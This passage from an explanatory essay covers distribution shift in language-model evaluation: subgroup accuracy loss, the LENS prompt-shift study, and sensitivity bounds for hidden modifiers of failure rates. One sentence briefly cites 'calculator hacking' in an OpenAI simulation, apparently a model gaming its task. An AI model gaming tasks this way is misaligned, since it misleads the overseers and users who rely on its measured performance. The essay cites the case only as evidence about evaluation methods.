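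Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to another readmission model, which had moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital that served different patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. The leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the difference in patient mix no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. Chatbot logs could easily contain the same kind of inconsistency, for example if one product counted the model's replies as messages and another did not.

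SHIFT's second stage flags a variable when the data fail to reject it as an explanation, so it will flag too many when the dataset is small. The first stage can miss real problems. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a conditional change confined to one subgroup in only 56% of trials, though the rival methods did worse. Detecting such a change in a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would probably take far more data.

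### What text changes

Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues designed their methods mainly for tables with one row per person and a few dozen columns. An evaluator can create columns for conversations by labelling each one with its request type, language and so on, although the labels may be less accurate for one population than for the other. The evaluator can instead use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Singh and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers to detect losses of accuracy in a model that classified online comments as toxic or not. A developer can't do much with a change in one of those numbers, however, so to find out which features of the comments were responsible, they would have needed concepts that somebody had named in advance.

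The choice of embedding, like the choice of request categories, also affects the split. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classified land use in satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onward. The first, an ordinary network, lost 7.4 points of accuracy on the newer images, all of it attributed to a change in the mix of image features. The second, which had learned features that looked alike in both periods, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 counted as conditional. Making the features look alike had mostly moved the loss from one part of the split to the other. The networks also made different predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding. A text embedding that ignored dialect could similarly make a change in who was writing look like a change in how often the same request failed.

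Overlap is hard to achieve when the description is the full text. If one product places the same standing instructions at the start of every conversation and the other doesn't, the two populations share no full contexts. The evaluator then has to remove text that identifies the product or use a coarser description.

Another difference is that a census can record whether someone has a job, but a person or an automated grader has to decide whether a chatbot's reply was a failure. If the grader makes more mistakes with one population, the difference in grading errors ends up in the conditional part.

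### A 73% loss that is not a failure rate

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) use a framework they call LENS to study changes in real prompts. They describe these changes as a kind of covariate shift and report that even moderate ones are associated with large drops in performance ("73% average loss"). This figure measures lost performance, not a 73% rise in failures.

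They took first messages from WildChat and grouped them by date, by location, and by how early and how heavily people had used the service. They then trained copies of three open-weight models on one group's prompts, with the OpenAI models' original replies as the answers to imitate. For comparison, they trained "oracle" copies on prompts from the target group. Both copies answered 100 other prompts from the target group, and GPT-4o picked the better reply. The 73% is the share of these contests that the first copy lost, averaged over 192 pairings of training and target groups. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

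| How the groups differed | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The published figures add up to slightly less than 100%.)

The 73% measures how much GPT-4o preferred a model trained on the target group's own prompts. It isn't a failure rate, because both replies in a contest may be correct and one better written, or both may be wrong. It also contains neither a mix part nor a conditional part, because the contest compares different models on the same prompts, whereas a gap between two populations comes from one model answering different people. To split a gap, Seegmiller and Preum would have to run a single model on both groups' prompts and count its failures by request type.

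Even as a contest score, a loss rate of 44% across dates shows a small disadvantage, because two equally good models that tied as often as those in the first row would each lose about 41% of the time.

In the other two rows, the loss rate was twice as high between types of user as between dates, and the size of the shift in prompts doesn't explain the difference. Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity of prompts with MAUVE, which gave 0.96 for random samples, 0.61 for different types of user and 0.54 for different dates. Prompts thus differed less between types of user than between dates. Near-copies may be part of the reason for the higher loss rate. Heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle may have trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test, even though the researchers kept the test prompts out of the training data.

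"Covariate shift" may still be the right name if the whole prompt is the covariate and the fixed-model argument holds, but the contests don't test this. The study has stronger evidence that the prompts change a great deal, especially between locations, where the MAUVE score was only 0.05.

### Allowing for a modifier nobody measured

An evaluator who has counted failures only in the source can't calculate the conditional part of the gap, so must allow for it some other way. In case B, reweighting by type gives an estimate of 3.08%. With 10,000 source requests, the 95% interval is about 2.5% to 3.6%, which excludes the true rate of 4.2%.

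An evaluator who suspects a particular variable but can't measure it can use a formula to estimate the bias from leaving it out. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Causal effect on a target population*, prove for treatment effects under a linear model that this bias is the product of how strongly the variable modifies the effect and how much of its shift the recorded variables leave unexplained. The product derived earlier for failure rates works the same way. In case B, non-English requests fail 2.8 points more often than English ones, averaged over the target's types, so each 10-point rise in the non-English share within types adds 0.28 points to the failure rate, and a 40-point rise adds 1.12. The evaluator can try several plausible values for both factors and see whether any would change the decision.

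Predicting the missing column from the others does not avoid this guesswork. Colnet and colleagues prove that doing so with a linear model gains nothing. Their formula also requires the variables to be related in the same way in both populations. A change to an app's menus, as in the earlier example, would break that condition.

A cruder allowance doesn't require naming the variable. Suppose the evaluator believes that the failure rate for each type could be up to 1.5 times higher or lower in the target than in the source. The estimate of 3.08% then becomes a range:

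$$\frac{3.08\%}{1.5} = 2.05\% \quad \text{to} \quad 3.08\% \times 1.5 = 4.62\%$$

The range contains the true rate of 4.2%, because the failure rates for coding and lookups are both about 1.36 times as high in the target. A factor of 1.2 would have given a range of 2.57% to 3.70%, which excludes the true rate. The source data can't show which factor is right, but knowledge about modifiers can limit it. If the worst plausible modifier doubles the chance of failure, a change in its share can change a task type's failure rate by a factor of at most 2.

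The calculation also works in reverse. A hospital that would accept a failure rate of 4% can divide that by 3.08% to find that its decision is safe unless failure rates are at least 1.3 times higher among its staff. In case B they are, but the hospital would at least know what assumption its decision relied on.

### A formal bound for comparisons

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for randomized trials. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same treatment, each outcome is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times as likely in the target as in the trial, where $\Lambda$ (lambda) is a chosen number of at least 1. It then finds the highest and lowest average outcomes possible under this assumption, given that the probabilities must add up to 1.

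A yes-or-no failure makes the calculation short. If the source's failure rate for a type is $p$, the highest possible rate in the target is

$$\min\left\{ \Lambda p,\;\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{\Lambda} \right\}$$

The first limit applies to failures, and the second keeps successes from becoming too rare. With $p$ = 4.4% and $\Lambda$ = 1.5, the limits are 6.6% and 36%, so the first is stricter. For rare failures, the formal bound and the simple factor therefore give the same range. On a hard benchmark that a model fails 60% of the time, the simple factor would allow a failure rate of 90%, but the formal bound is 73%.

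The bound is mainly used to compare treatments, which here are models. In the earlier example, a new model halves the failure rate for both types, and the estimated target rates are 2.8% for the old model and 1.4% for the new one. With $\Lambda$ = 1.2, the old model's rate could be as low as 2.33% and the new model's as high as 1.68%, so the new model is still better. The conclusion first comes into doubt when $1.4\Lambda = 2.8/\Lambda$, at a $\Lambda$ of about 1.41. Asiaee and colleagues call this value the tipping point and suggest reporting it so that readers can judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

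The bound is conservative because it allows the same unmeasured variable to raise one model's failure rate while lowering the other's. Kannada had opposite effects of this kind on Qwen's and Gemma's refusals. But two successive versions of one model will often fail with the same users, and then the uncertainty about which version is better is smaller than the bound implies.

In their simulations, Asiaee and colleagues compared the bounds with an ordinary confidence interval that ignored unmeasured variables. In one comparison, the ordinary interval contained the true effect about 70% of the time, while the bounds with $\Lambda$ = 2 always contained it but were more than three times as wide. Enlarging the trial made the ordinary interval narrower and less likely to contain the true effect.

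Asiaee and colleagues suggest judging what $\Lambda$ is reasonable by looking at how much outcomes differ between groups that the data do distinguish, such as younger and older participants. In the customer service experiment, covering a complete switch from Standard American English speakers to AAVE speakers would require a $\Lambda$ of about 1.28, the ratio of the agent's success rates with the two groups. This is only a rough guide, as Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge, and an unmeasured variable could matter more than any measured one.

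### Whether the visible shift limits the hidden one

Choosing a factor would be easier if the shift in recorded variables indicated how large the conditional shift might be. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, found such a pattern in two large projects in which laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. They analyzed 680 studies at 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses, and used the results at each site to predict those at others.

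Adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology did not reliably bring a prediction closer to the other site's result. The adjusted 95% prediction intervals contained that result too rarely, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment.

However, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the shift in the recorded variables when the researchers measured both in standard deviations. For the recorded variables, they divided the change in each variable's average by that variable's standard deviation, then combined these values. For the conditional shift, they divided the change in the outcome that the recorded variables didn't explain by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. Without this scaling, either the pattern disappeared or the intervals based on it were much wider.

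Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random disturbances make one site different from another. Such disturbances would not be expected to affect only the unrecorded variables, so a small shift in the recorded variables suggests a small shift in the unrecorded ones. They apply this reasoning only to studies whose organizers tried to keep conditions the same. If one study recruited university students and the next recruited middle-aged people, the difference would be deliberate and the reasoning might fail.

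Many of the shifts that matter for language models are deliberate in this sense, as when a company launches its product in a new country or sells it to hospitals, or when an evaluator writes test questions to be difficult. A change of setting can even alter failure rates without any visible shift, as it did for calculator hacking in OpenAI's simulation. Inferring a small hidden shift from a small visible one would have been badly wrong there.

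Even where the pattern held, it would also be of little use for rare failures. In case B, the coding share rises by 40 points, which is one standard deviation in the source. The conditional change of 1.12 points is only 0.09 standard deviations, because individual yes-or-no outcomes vary so much around a low average. The visible shift is therefore larger than the hidden one, as Jin and colleagues would expect. But a hidden shift of up to one standard deviation could put the target's failure rate anywhere from 0% to about 16%.

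The bound is tighter when the populations are similar. If coding's share rose only from 20% to 22%, the visible shift would be 0.05 standard deviations, and the failure rate would be between about 1.2% and 2.5%. Users might differ this little from one month to the next, mostly for the kind of small, unplanned reasons that Jin and colleagues have in mind.

The measure also depends on which variables the logs contain. It averages over all of them, so adding three columns that don't change to the one for request type would halve the visible shift in case B without reducing the hidden shift. To test whether the pattern holds for language models, researchers would need failure counts from many populations that use the same model, with the same variables recorded in each. An evaluator who has only one source population and no failure counts from the target can't test it, and would find a factor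 based on known modifiers easier to defend.
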